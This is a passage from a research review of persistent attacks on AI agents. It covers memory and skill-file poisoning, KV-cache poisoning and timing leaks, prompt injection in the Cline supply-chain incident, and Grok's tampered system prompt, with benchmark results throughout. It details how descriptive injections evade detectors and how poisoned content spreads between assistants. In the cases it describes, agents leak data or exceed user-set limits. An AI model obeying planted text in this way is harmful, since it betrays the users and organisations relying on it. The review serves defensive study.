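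Legitimate memory entries can keep an agent from retrieving malicious ones. In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested this with an agent that answers questions about patient records. The attacker used ordinary questions to try to make the agent return one patient's data when staff asked about another. For each new question, the agent searched its memory for the three most similar past questions. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and about 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When it started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama-3.1-8B.

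When the system retrieved ten entries instead of three, the attack became effective again, and its success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. A longer list gives the model more useful examples, but it is also more likely to include a malicious entry that would not have ranked in the top three.

Sunil and colleagues suggest that a real hospital system, with far more records, would be much harder to attack, but their experiment is too narrow to support this. It used one pair of patients and two small, older models. It also compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The malicious entries named a second patient, which increased their distance from a clean question. Most modern systems compare meaning instead. It is also unclear at which step the attack failed, because the researchers explain their "injection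 success rate" as retrieval for one model and as acceptance into memory for the other.

GhostWriter succeeded even though each agent already had memories from five simulated working days. Two differences may explain this. Torres and colleagues wrote their messages to match expected requests, and not all of their messages had to compete with an earlier correct answer. When there is one, the attacker can claim that it is out of date, as in their main illustration, an email announcing that a colleague has a new address. In the supplier example, a correct account number in memory might protect the employee from a stray false one, but perhaps not from a note that the supplier has changed banks. This is a guess, because neither study compared the two cases.

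### Facts, instructions and past examples

Once the malicious content is in the context, its form affects whether the model acts on it. In the GhostWriter tests, the average rate of harmful behaviour was about 60%. Torres and colleagues say they measured this after retrieval, in which case the rate for the whole attack would be somewhat lower. They tried two versions of each message, one that gave direct orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests.

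Neither version worked better for every attack. Orders worked well for making the agent give wrong information or secretly copy messages to an outsider, with success rates of up to 100% for some combinations of agent and model. They worked worst for obtaining private information, where the descriptive version did better. The descriptive version did poorly when the attack required the agent to exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending an email without review. Torres and colleagues suggest that agents treat a politely worded suggestion as optional. However, the descriptive version was much harder to detect. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injections flagged 85% of the orders and only 6% of the descriptive messages.

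The way a memory system presents its entries also affects the outcome of an attack. ExpeL gives the model records of past attempts at tasks as examples, whereas most of the other systems present stored text as facts. ExpeL had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour in the GhostWriter tests, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. However, the standard prompt injection took effect immediately in 92% of ExpeL's tests and almost never worked on most of the other agents, so ExpeL is not the safest design overall.

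The evidence on preferences conflicts. In the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, attempts to change an agent's preferences seldom succeeded. In the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, false memories about behaviour, many of them preferences, influenced 42% to 85% of related conversations once the system had retrieved them. This may be because a model treats a note that the user prefers a certain brand as a fact about the user, so following it looks like good service. That reason would not apply to an attempt to change the agent's own criteria. The two studies also used different models and scoring, and Xie and colleagues measured the success of the whole attack, while the higher figures measure only the influence of memories already retrieved.

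Pulipaka and colleagues found that models were less likely to save false memories aimed at actions than those aimed at behaviour. But once a false memory aimed at actions reached the context of a related task, models acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate at both steps, saving 6.5% of these memories with the memory tool and acting on 60% of those it received. Its protection came almost entirely from refusing to save them, so much of that protection would presumably be lost if a false memory entered by another route, such as an import from another assistant.

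### Storing an instruction without acting on it

Jun Wen Leong's *Injection-Execution Dissociation* tests separately whether an agent stores a malicious instruction and whether it later acts on it. The attacker's document looks like a company compliance rule and tells staff to copy outgoing emails to an outside address. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it finds. Two unrelated sessions follow, and in the fourth the user asks for a draft of a project email. The email tools are simulated, and the index contains only three documents, so the agent is almost certain to find the malicious rule.

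Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Seven sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, and another eleven did so less often. Three models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5, stored the attacker's address in most or all of 40 runs but never sent anything to it.

A second experiment showed that those three models can follow the stored instruction when the task involves sending email. In the first experiment, the user had asked only for a draft, and the three models had sent almost no email to anyone, so not copying in the attacker did not show that they would refuse to. When the request supplied the content and asked the agent to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A model that does not act on a stored instruction today may do so when the task changes.

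Two mistakes in the project's earlier stages made models look safe when the attack had actually failed at an earlier step. In an initial test of 21 models, none sent anything to the attacker in 210 runs, because the malicious document was missing from the retrieval index. Later, a faulty memory tool saved a label instead of the rule. GPT-5.1 sent emails to the attacker in none of ten runs with the fault and in all ten without it. The October 2026 revision replaced the affected results. A study that reports a low overall attack success rate therefore needs to show that the malicious content reached the model.

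Leong also removed the tool that the agent uses to read back its stored facts. This stopped the attack on eight of nine openly available models run locally, and the results for the ninth did not reproduce. But three other models found the original document, which was still in the retrieval index, and reconstructed the rule from it. The attack succeeded in 32.5% to 97.5% of their runs.

### Files passed between skills

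An agent loads a skill file to follow its instructions, so an attacker who has changed the file can give orders directly instead of disguising them as facts. Many skills also include code, which can alter data when the agent runs it, even if the model never reads a malicious sentence.

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues studied attacks that use one skill to plant content and another to exploit it. For example, one skill might summarise customer records, and another might send the summary to a support portal in a later session. The attacker changes the first skill so that the agent adds a malicious request to the summary, and the second so that the agent carries out the request. Between sessions, the researchers erased the conversation but kept the files. They built 270 cases from 30 such workflows and ran them on seven models in three command-line agents (Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Claude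 Code).

The attacks achieved their goal in 64.7% of the 1,890 runs, with rates from 46.7% to 77.4% depending on the model. Liao and colleagues found that the attack followed its intended path in 50.2% of runs, causing harm in the second session through a file from the first. The remaining successes took some other route, such as doing the damage in the first session. In 53.0% of all runs, the agent achieved the attacker's goal and also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only that the task was done would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

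Attacks succeeded more often when they passed false information between sessions than when they passed instructions. The full path succeeded in 61.0% of cases in which the first skill recorded a false fact, such as marking an unsolved problem as resolved, and in 49.5% of cases in which the file contained an instruction. Two of the seven models were exceptions. The rates were equal for GPT-5.4-mini, and false facts succeeded slightly less often than instructions for Gemini-3.6-Flash. Changes to the first skill's code completed the path in 59.0% of cases, compared with 44.4% for changes to its written instructions.

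These rates probably exaggerate what a poisoned file could do alone. The attacker also controls the second skill, so the agent receives new malicious instructions in the same session as the harm. Liao and colleagues did not test a malicious file with an honest second skill, which would have isolated the file's effect. The agents also ran without anyone approving their actions. An attacker would have to get two packages installed, and the user would have to run them in the right order.

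To clean up after such an attack, a company has to remove the two skills and correct the files and databases they altered, because a legitimate skill or an employee may later rely on false information left there.

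## Can an attack that changes only the context have lasting or shared effects?

In the simplest prompt injection, the change to the context lasts only as long as the session. Suppose a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to recommend early payment. When an employee asks the company's assistant to summarise the email, the summary recommends early payment. The employee's next session starts without the instruction, and no colleague's session contains it. If an agent runs continuously, though, a session may last weeks.

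An attack that changes only the context can cause lasting or shared harm, even though the text itself is ephemeral. An action taken during the session may be irreversible, or software may save part of the text. A server may reuse the model's calculations for someone else's request. Some context, such as the system prompt, comes from a central file that every session loads.

### Actions that outlast the session

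In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers had been using a language model to sort GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that the model could run commands and edit files, and that any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. An attacker could therefore inject instructions through the issue's title.

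The security researcher Adnan Khan published the weakness on 9 February, and Cline's maintainers deleted the workflow the same day, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Eight days later, someone made an unauthorised release using a publishing token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. An incident entry by isotope13, *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*, traces the token to the deleted workflow and notes that nobody had revoked it.

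Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) says the package differed from the previous release only in a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent that users had not asked for. The compromised version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline had published a corrected one by 11:23 a.m. The Hacker News (2026) reported that everyone who installed the compromised version in those roughly eight hours was affected. Withdrawing the package stopped new installations, but OpenClaw would have stayed on a user's computer until someone removed it.

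By 17 February the workflow no longer existed and the attacker needed only the token, so clearing the model's context or restoring its weights would have achieved nothing. The payload was mild, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others, but the difference does not depend on the state of the AI system. Cline could revoke a token, and a bank may be able to recall a payment if the company notices in time, but a company cannot make a customer list secret again once an outsider has seen it.

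Maloyan and Namiot propose that an agent's software should check any action whose effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session, or changes something that another party will later read. Sending a message, contacting a server and scheduling a job all qualify. The rule depends on where the effect goes, so it applies equally whether the instruction behind the action came from a poisoned memory or exists only in the current context.

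### When a note becomes a store

Suppose the assistant reads the email with the false account number and writes a summary. So far the number is only in the context. Agents often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary to save space, and the number may remain in that summary after the email has left the context window. It still disappears when the session ends.

The classification changes when the software saves the summary where a later session can load it. From then on, closing the conversation is no longer a complete repair. The note does no harm until a later session retrieves it, but a defender who waited for that to reclassify the attack would leave a false payment record in place until someone asked about the supplier.

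An injection can be written to memory without a request from the user, since some products extract memories automatically. If a product does this when a conversation closes, closing the conversation saves the injection instead of ending it, as it would an ordinary injection.

Saved text counts as a persistent store here only if it later reaches a model. A transcript containing an attacker's email is outside the system's state if a company keeps it only for its auditors. It becomes part of that state if the company lets an agent search the archive or trains a model on it, which could happen years after the attacker sent the email.

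A summary can also hide where its content came from. Maloyan and Namiot would have the software attach source labels to every item, recording the channel, the sender and the device, and carry those labels over to anything derived from it:

Π(summary) = the union, over all inputs x, of τ(x) ∪ Π(x)

Here τ(x) is the set of labels that x received on arrival, and Π(x) is the set it has accumulated from earlier sources. A note based on an employee's request and a supplier's email would carry the labels of both, however the model reworded it. The software could then detect before a payment that an outsider had contributed to the account number.

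The drawback is that labels are never removed. Maloyan and Namiot treat everything that has appeared in the context as a possible influence on the next action, so after one untrusted email, every later action in that session is labeled and the owner has to approve more of them. Their proof that the scheme works depends on seven assumptions about the deployment. The accompanying code implements five of the ten checkpoints the scheme needs.

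### Reusing the model's calculations

A model does not work directly on text. It converts each token into a list of numbers and revises that list through many layers. At each layer it computes a key and a value for every token:

K = H·W_K and V = H·W_V

H contains the current representations of the tokens, and W_K and W_V are part of the weights. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token's query, Q, with the keys of the tokens before it and uses the results to mix their values:

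attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)·V

The softmax turns the comparisons into proportions that add up to one, d is the length of each key, and M stops a token from drawing on later ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so servers keep them in a key-value cache (KV cache) instead of recomputing them for every new token.

After the first layer, a token's representation contains information from the tokens before it. The cached numbers for a sentence therefore depend on the text before it as well as on its own words.

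This causes no trouble in the usual form of reuse, called prefix caching, in which a server reuses a cache only if a new request begins with exactly the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how servers check this. They divide the text into blocks and give each block an identifier computed from its own tokens and the identifier of the block before it:

h₀ = hash(block 0), hⱼ = hash(hⱼ₋₁, block j)

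A match at block j thus requires the text to be identical from the beginning through that block. The model would have computed the same numbers from that text without the cache, so the cache adds no influence beyond that of the text.

Some newer systems save the cache for a passage and reuse it when the text that preceded the passage is no longer in the context. In October 2026, Zhu, Jung and Szyller showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*. They studied a system that stores the caches of past answers and gives them to the model for similar questions, much as a retrieval index supplies documents. A user satisfied with an answer can add it to a store that all users share.

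The attacker leads the model through misleading reasoning and then to a harmless-looking reply that contains the wrong answer. The system discards the reasoning and keeps the reply, but it computed the reply's cache while the reasoning was still in the context. Zhu and colleagues express what remains as a difference:

Δ = C(reply, after the reasoning) − C(reply, alone)

C stands for the cached keys and values. The reply is worded the same in both terms, so reading the stored text does not reveal Δ.

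The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on science questions and two sets of programming tasks. When the later question was the one the attacker had prepared for, the attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The reply contains the wrong answer, so its text alone could explain some of that success. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a cache computed from the reply alone. The attack succeeded less often for every model and task, which supports the claim that discarded reasoning continued to influence the model.

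With different but related questions, the attack succeeded 16% to 46% of the time. The results for science questions, 20% to 24%, are weak evidence because those questions offer four options, and the models sometimes chose the attacker's option even without a poisoned cache. The programming results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to write code with the attacker's chosen fault by chance.

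The experiment may have favoured the attacker because the researchers built the store in advance from poisoned examples, apparently with no honest answers to compete with them. Sunil and colleagues found that a few legitimate entries in an agent's memory were enough to defeat most attacks. The original researchers also tested separately whether an attacker could get a system to produce suitable reasoning and replies through ordinary chat. Their search succeeded in 91.1% of 90 trials, each limited to 20 calls to the system.

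The researchers tried only one prompt-injection detector, and it flagged just 1% of the stored replies, which contained wrong answers rather than instructions. The researchers suggest inspecting all the text that contributed to a cache before the cache is stored, though this would take more computation. A system could also recompute the cache from the reply alone, which would remove the hidden influence but leave the wrong answer in the text.

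This cache is a persistent store, like the per-user caches that Lin and colleagues describe. An operator who audits it by reading the saved replies will miss part of what the attacker changed.

### Caches that serve several users

Most providers run many customers' requests on the same machines. By default, their prefix caches match requests by text alone. *Governing the KV Cache* notes that a cache entry's identifier has no link to the customer who sent the request. If a thousand customers' requests start with the same system prompt, the server needs only one cached copy of that prompt.

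*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) considers a customer who uses Rowhammer to disturb the memory of a shared graphics processor. Because requests share a single copy of a cache block, one flipped bit immediately affects every current and future request that uses the block. The weights and everyone's prompts remain intact, so checking either would find nothing. Presumably the corruption ends when the server discards the block and recomputes it, which a busy service may not do for a popular prompt.

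*BlockJack* (2026) attacks the table that records which cached blocks belong to which request. A fault in the table makes one customer's request read another customer's blocks. The attacker's reply may then reveal the victim's context, or the victim's answer may draw on context the attacker supplied. In the second case, malicious context crosses from one user's session to another's without passing through a memory or a document. The researchers obtained leaks from seven models and covertly degraded answers in seven served models. They demonstrated the underlying memory fault in Rowhammer experiments.

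A semantic cache instead saves finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar in meaning to an earlier one. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which attackers planted entries that the system later served to other people. Since the system can return such an entry without running the model, making the model more resistant to injection would not help.

Sharing a cache can also expose information without changing anything. A server replies faster when it has already cached the beginning of a request, so an attacker can send guesses and time the replies. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how a series of such probes can reveal particular strings in other users' prompts. However, the timing difference is harder to detect on a busy server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the gap between cached and uncached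 reply times on a live server. The gap shrank from 0.78 standard deviations when the server was quiet to 0.21 when two background workers were sending requests. Tests on quiet servers may therefore exaggerate the risk.

A provider can prevent this kind of leak by giving each customer a separate cache. This slows responses by an amount that depends on the model and on how much text customers have in common. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), separation lengthened the wait for the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. *CachePrune* describes a larger loss, saying that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gained from caching.

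### One prompt for every user

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users of the social network X, who can summon Grok by replying to a post, had asked it about baseball, video games and a picture of a dog at a show.

xAI published an explanation, which VentureBeat reproduced in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or publish the altered wording. The motive is unknown, so the change may not have been an attack in the strict sense, but an attacker with the same access could have done the same thing.

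xAI gave no end time. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reported that the behaviour went on "for hours" and had stopped by that afternoon. Even if "afternoon" means six in the evening Pacific time, it lasted less than 15 hours. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) also dates the fixes to the same day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) says xAI reversed the modification, so the episode ended because someone corrected the prompt. No user could have ended it by starting a new conversation.

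The change could affect anyone who asked the bot a question on X. In its statement, xAI mentioned only that bot's prompt, which doesn't show that people using Grok elsewhere got the same answers. xAI also didn't say how many users or replies were affected. Because the replies were public, they also reached people who hadn't asked Grok anything. Someone later deleted most of the replies, which was a separate fix from correcting the prompt.

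Outsiders could not easily tell what had changed. Before xAI explained the incident, The Atlantic suggested that the cause might be a new system prompt, additional training, altered program code, or the influence of posts that Grok was retrieving from X. These causes involve different states and would need different repairs, but any of them could have produced the same strange replies. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck suspected deliberate instructions because the answers were nearly identical whatever people asked. That turned out to be a good guess, although a backdoor or a heavily biased training set might also produce repetitive answers.

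xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders could review changes. A second incident, in July 2025, exposed a weakness in this remedy. xAI blamed an update to code that runs before the bot, and KEYT reported the company's statement that the update was active for 16 hours. The developer Simon Willison found that wording xAI blamed for the behaviour was missing from the published history of its prompts, which the company was updating by hand. Anyone who monitored only the published file would have missed part of the text that was shaping Grok's answers.

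### Should mechanism or storage decide the class?

Grok's altered prompt and the supplier's email share a mechanism because the model processes both as text in its context, and neither changes the weights. The same is true of a saved memory, a wiki page or a skill file once the system has loaded it. A class based on mechanism would therefore include almost every attack that doesn't change the weights, whether it affects one conversation or a whole service.

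It is better to classify attacks on the context by how the text is stored and shared. A system prompt outlasts each session and reaches the model again in the next one, so it meets the definition of a persistent store. It differs from one employee's saved memory in that many more people share it. By the same test, a saved KV cache is also a persistent store, while an unsaved email is ephemeral.

The main objection is that an attack's class then depends on the product. The same email is ephemeral in an assistant that saves nothing but becomes a stored change in one that saves a summary of every conversation, so a researcher who has only the email cannot classify it. Mechanism is easier to classify by, because an analyst can often identify it from the text alone. But the two products need different repairs, and using the same label for both would hide that. The class should therefore describe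 an attack on a particular deployment, with the mechanism recorded beside it.

Neither basis accounts for the Cline incident. An injection can be ephemeral, in a context that nobody saves or shares, and still expose a publishing token that an outsider uses a week later to put software on strangers' computers. An incident record needs a separate entry for what the session did while the injected text was in its context.

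## How long does each change last, and how many users does it reach?

Most studies test attacks on only one kind of state, and they differ in the models they use and how they define success. Their results therefore can't show whether a poisoned memory is more dangerous than a poisoned skill file. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, with a benchmark that runs the same attack strategies through session context, memory and skill files. It covers what the paper calls Sleeper Attacks, in which an agent picks up malicious content while handling one request and does the harm while handling a later, harmless one.

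### The same attacks in three kinds of state

The benchmark has 474 base cases, each in four versions. In three of them the content waits in one of the three states. In the fourth, the attack has to work at once, during the request that exposes the agent to the content. That makes 1,896 test cases, which Li and colleagues ran on seven models. The cases use three strategies:

- Planted instruction: the agent keeps an order and carries it out later.
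- Incomplete instruction: the order lacks some details, so the agent has to get them from the user before it can do the harm.
- Corrupted fact: a false value replaces a saved one, and a later legitimate request relies on it.

In one run with an incomplete instruction, the agent had saved the attacker's note in a skill for location searches. When the user asked about coffee shops, the agent first asked for the ID of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. It gave that person access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops.

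The mean attack success rates over the seven models were:

| Strategy | At once | Session context | Memory | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Incomplete instruction | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Every form of waiting made the attacks more successful on average. A test that checks only whether an agent immediately obeys a malicious web page will therefore miss much of the risk.

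The ranking of the three states is much less certain. Skill files have the highest mean for planted instructions, but they were the most vulnerable state for only one model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, where the rate was 92.6%. Memory was the most vulnerable for three models and session context for the other three. Without Gemini-3.1-Pro, the means would be about 34% for memory and 30% for both skill files and session context. Session context has the highest mean for corrupted facts, but skill files had a higher rate than session context on four of the seven models. A developer would have to test the model in use to find out which state is most vulnerable.

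For corrupted facts, much of the difference comes from the saving step. A false value in the session is already in the model's context, while one in a store has to reach that context first. Agents changed the memory in 70.3% of cases and the skill file in 65.6%. When they did, the attack succeeded about 58% of the time through memory and 90% through skill files. So a corrupted skill file was harder to create than a corrupted session, but more dangerous once it existed.

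Several features of the design limit the comparison. The second request came in the same session as the first, so the earlier conversation, including the malicious content, may still have been in the agent's context even in tests of memory or skills. The agent also had standing instructions to review all its saved memory at the start of each request and to read the relevant skill before using a tool, whereas a product that searches its memory would miss some entries. Li and colleagues developed separate attack wording for each combination of strategy and state, so better wording for one state could change the order.

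A fixed rule scored each case by checking the agent's tool calls for the attacker's values. Two people independently reviewed 100 of the cases, and both judged nine of the rules incorrect, so differences of a few points between states mean little.

The main benchmark simulates its tools, which let Li and colleagues test payments and physical devices safely. They also ran 150 cases on each of two models in OpenCode, a real coding agent, with working file, database and web operations in isolated workspaces. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases on one model and 39.3% on the other. This shows that the attacks can succeed without simulated tools, though these cases covered only synthetic reporting tasks. Neither experiment involved more than one user or an attack on the weights.

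### Twenty requests later, and in a new session

Li and colleagues then delayed the harmful request by inserting harmless ones before it. They tested this only with corrupted facts and only on Qwen3.5-Plus. Over 20 interactions, the success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for attacks through session context, from 49.3% to 42.7% for attacks through memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% for attacks through skill files.

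The fall for session context is large, but the falls for skill files and memory are small enough to be chance, given about 150 runs per figure. Skill files clearly held their effect better than session context did. Memory also held its effect, but it started lower, and by the twentieth interaction the attack had succeeded in 61 runs through each of memory and session context. A longer test might have shown a difference between those two.

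This experiment measures how much other text dilutes a change, which is only part of durability. The added requests were not designed to correct the false value or trigger a cleanup of the memory, but an employee who uses an assistant for three months may do both. Twenty requests are also a poor measure of calendar time, since a busy user makes that many in a day.

In a separate test on Qwen3.5-Plus and the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash, Li and colleagues took the cases in which the agent had saved the malicious content but the attack had then failed. They opened a new session and made another harmless request that could trigger the saved content. They excluded session context from this test because none of it carries over to a new session.

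| Strategy and state | Qwen3.5-Plus, first session | After a second chance | Qwen3.5-Flash, first session | After a second chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction, memory | 41.0% | 85.6% | 8.5% | 18.3% |
| Planted instruction, skill file | 27.2% | 28.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Corrupted fact, memory | 60.7% | 94.3% | 27.6% | 57.1% |
| Corrupted fact, skill file | 91.7% | 93.6% | 100% | 100% |

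These percentages cover only cases where the agent saved the content. On Qwen3.5-Plus, about three quarters of the planted instructions that had sat unused in memory worked in the new session, compared with about 2% of those in skill files. It is unclear why they differ. An attack that fails in the session where it arrived may still need cleaning up, because saved instructions can work later.

The rates after a second chance are cumulative, so they don't estimate how often a single attempt succeeds. The researchers also did not replay the attacks that had already succeeded, so it is unknown how often one entry does harm repeatedly, which is the more important question for a false account number.

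No comparable figure exists for changes to the weights. The backdoor studies measured whether backdoors survived further training, which removed them almost completely in some cases and had almost no effect in others. Stages of training and user requests are different units, so these experiments can't be used to place the four kinds of change on one scale of durability.

### What makes a change fade or renew itself

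Some false information loses its effect without anyone deleting it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which tested 20 models, reports that persistence depended on the type of contamination and not on the size of the model. The models corrected false facts that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A claim that Paris is in Italy would presumably fade this way, but a false bank account number for a supplier would not, because the model has never learned the right one.

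Other changes renew themselves. Lin and colleagues describe work on "zombie agents", in which later memory updates refresh an injected payload and keep it active across sessions. They also describe a study of agents that learn new skills from records of their own work. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, though some loss remained. The effects of an entry planted by an attacker can therefore last much longer than the entry itself.

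*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures the two separately. It consists of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. Each task runs in its own session, but the agent's memory carries over from one task to the next. The agent retrieves from this memory before each task and writes to it afterwards. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of one tool's output, and ordinary tasks follow, up to 60 sessions in the longest sequences.

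When poisoned content reaches a later session, the benchmark records which memory entry it came from. Yang and colleagues call this persistence if the entry dates from the session in which the attacker's text arrived, and propagation if the agent wrote or rewrote the entry later. Suppose an email leads an agent to save a note that its user wants copies of all invoices sent to an outside address. When the agent later sends a copy, its memory software records that it did so. That record can lead the agent to send the next copy, even if someone has deleted the original note.

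The benchmark also has two measures of how much later work an attack affects. If z is 1 for a task on which the agent carries out the attacker's aim and 0 otherwise, then

behavioural reach = share of runs in which z = 1 at least once after the attack

task-level reach = sum of z over all later tasks ÷ number of later tasks

Suppose an agent is tested in five runs with ten later tasks each, and it does the harmful thing exactly once in three of the runs. Behavioural reach is 60% (3 of 5 runs), but task-level reach is 6% (3 of 50 tasks). An operator needs the first figure to know whether the system is vulnerable and the second to estimate the damage.

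Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems that store information as extracted facts, linked notes, graphs or layered records. All were susceptible, but what happened afterwards differed greatly between them. Refining the attack text for a particular memory system raised success by roughly 2% to 31%, so a design may look safe against standard text partly because the attacker hasn't adapted to it. In 31 of the 155 sequences, the memory already held an average of 48 earlier conversations, as it might for an established user. These sequences address a weakness of tests that begin with an empty store, although every sequence still has just one agent.

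### Changes that cross from one user to another

An agent that serves a team often has one memory for everyone. *SMSR* (2026) points out that, unlike a library of company documents, such a memory is added to by nearly every interaction. This makes the agent useful, but it also lets one user's messages shape the answers that all later users receive. *MemPoison* gives the examples of assistants that summarise a shared conversation in Slack or Discord, and of medical assistants whose notes on one consultation reach several clinicians. An attacker needs only one compromised account to add to the memory of either kind of assistant.

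These descriptions explain how a change could spread, but the numbers usually quoted with them measure something narrower. *SMSR* reports that an earlier attack, MINJA, had an injection success rate of about 98% in shared agents. That rate measures only how often the attack writes its entries to memory. The number of people who then receive a bad answer depends on later steps. Legitimate entries can disrupt those steps, as they did in the patient-record experiments by Sunil and colleagues.

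Sharing can also spread errors that nobody planted. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies unintentional contamination between users of agents with shared state. An employee might tell the assistant that a supplier bills in euros, which is true for their subsidiary but misleads staff at another. If one user's note has distorted another's answers, an investigator can't conclude from that alone that there was an attack.

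Giving each user a private memory removes the shared store, and in the supplier example it limited the false account number to one employee. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests whether that limit holds when users exchange files. In its simulated workplaces and households, each person has a separate assistant with its own memory, and the assistants cannot contact one another. Alice asks her assistant to read a report that contains malicious text. The assistant saves the text to memory and later includes it in a handover document that Alice requests. Bob's assistant reads the document and repeats the process.

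In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hand-overs. The users made only ordinary requests for their assistants to read, write and edit files.

That result depends on a web service run by the attacker. In the main version of the attack, each affected assistant also passes its new documents through this service, which restores the full malicious text. When assistants had to reproduce the text from memory alone, they shortened and paraphrased it, and the attack weakened with every step. Blocking assistants from sending files to unknown servers would stop the stronger version, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that many organisations don't do this, since the agent it tested can reach any public website by default. The researchers had also tuned the attack text separately for each model, on practice simulations kept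 separate from the test.

The share of agents reached also depends on how busy the group is. Over the whole simulation, an agent received an average of 1.2 files from other agents at the lightest workload and 4.6 at the heaviest. Because every file received was sent by another agent, the average number sent is the same. An attack keeps growing only if each affected agent passes it to more than one other on average. This requires roughly more than 83% of exchanges to carry the attack at the lightest workload (1 ÷ 1.2), but only 22% at the heaviest (1 ÷ 4.6). The true thresholds are higher, because files sent before an agent is affected cannot carry the attack and some recipients already have it. Still, the same attack could die out in a household and spread through an office, and a percentage from a small group that constantly exchanges files is not a reliable estimate for a whole company.

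A false fact can spread from one assistant's memory to another's without an instruction to copy itself. If the employee's assistant takes the wrong account number from memory and puts it into a payment schedule, a colleague's assistant may save it as ordinary information. Keeping a memory private therefore works well to limit who can read it directly, but other people's assistants can still pick up its contents from what its owner writes.

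### Estimating exposure in the supplier example

A simple estimate combines durability and blast radius:

expected affected interactions = users sharing the state × interactions per user per day × days until removal × chance that the change takes effect in an interaction

The values below are invented, to show how the factors work together.

| Place of the false number | Users | Interactions per user per day | Days until removal | Chance of effect | Expected affected interactions |
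|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee's memory | 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.02 | 18 |
| Shared retrieval index | 2,000 | 5 | 14 | 0.001 | 140 |
| Weights, rare trigger | 1,000,000 | 5 | 120 | 0.0000001 | 60 |

The index has the highest total of affected interactions, although it is corrected soonest and has far fewer users than the model. A million people use the backdoored model for four months, but the backdoor activates so rarely that it affects fewer interactions than a wiki page does in two weeks. Ranking the changes by durability alone or by blast radius alone would give a different order.

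The order could also change easily under different assumptions. If someone corrected the wiki page after two days, its total would drop to 20. If the backdoor responded to a common phrase instead of a rare one, and took effect in one interaction in 10,000, its total would be 60,000. The chance of effect has the widest range of any factor, and defenders know the least about it.

That last factor contains several steps. In the earlier calculation for a poisoned memory, 30% of questions about the supplier produced a wrong answer once the entry was in place. A chance of 0.02 per interaction would then mean that about one interaction in 15 concerns the supplier. Task-level reach in *MemoryDojo* estimates the whole factor directly if the benchmark's tasks resemble the user's own. The formula also assumes that the attacker has already made the change. If the attacker succeeded only 80% of the time,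 the expected total for the memory would be 14.4 instead of 18.

An attacker's choice of trigger affects how likely the attack is to take effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept an instruction in session context and varied what triggered it. When the trigger was the use of a particular tool, the attack succeeded in 12.0% of cases on both Qwen models. When it was a mention of time in the user's request, such as a deadline, the attack succeeded in 88.0% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 82.0% on Qwen3.5-Flash. The trigger was always present in these tests, but in real use the chance per interaction also depends on how often users mention a deadline.

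The number of affected interactions can differ from the number of affected people. In the memory case, all 18 interactions involve one employee. In the index case, perhaps a dozen people would have nearly all of the 140 affected interactions, because questions about paying a supplier come mostly from the finance department. If every interaction with the index had the same independent chance of going wrong, the 140 would be spread across about 135 people. For the backdoor, the 60 interactions would probably involve 60 people at different companies, none of whom would see a pattern.

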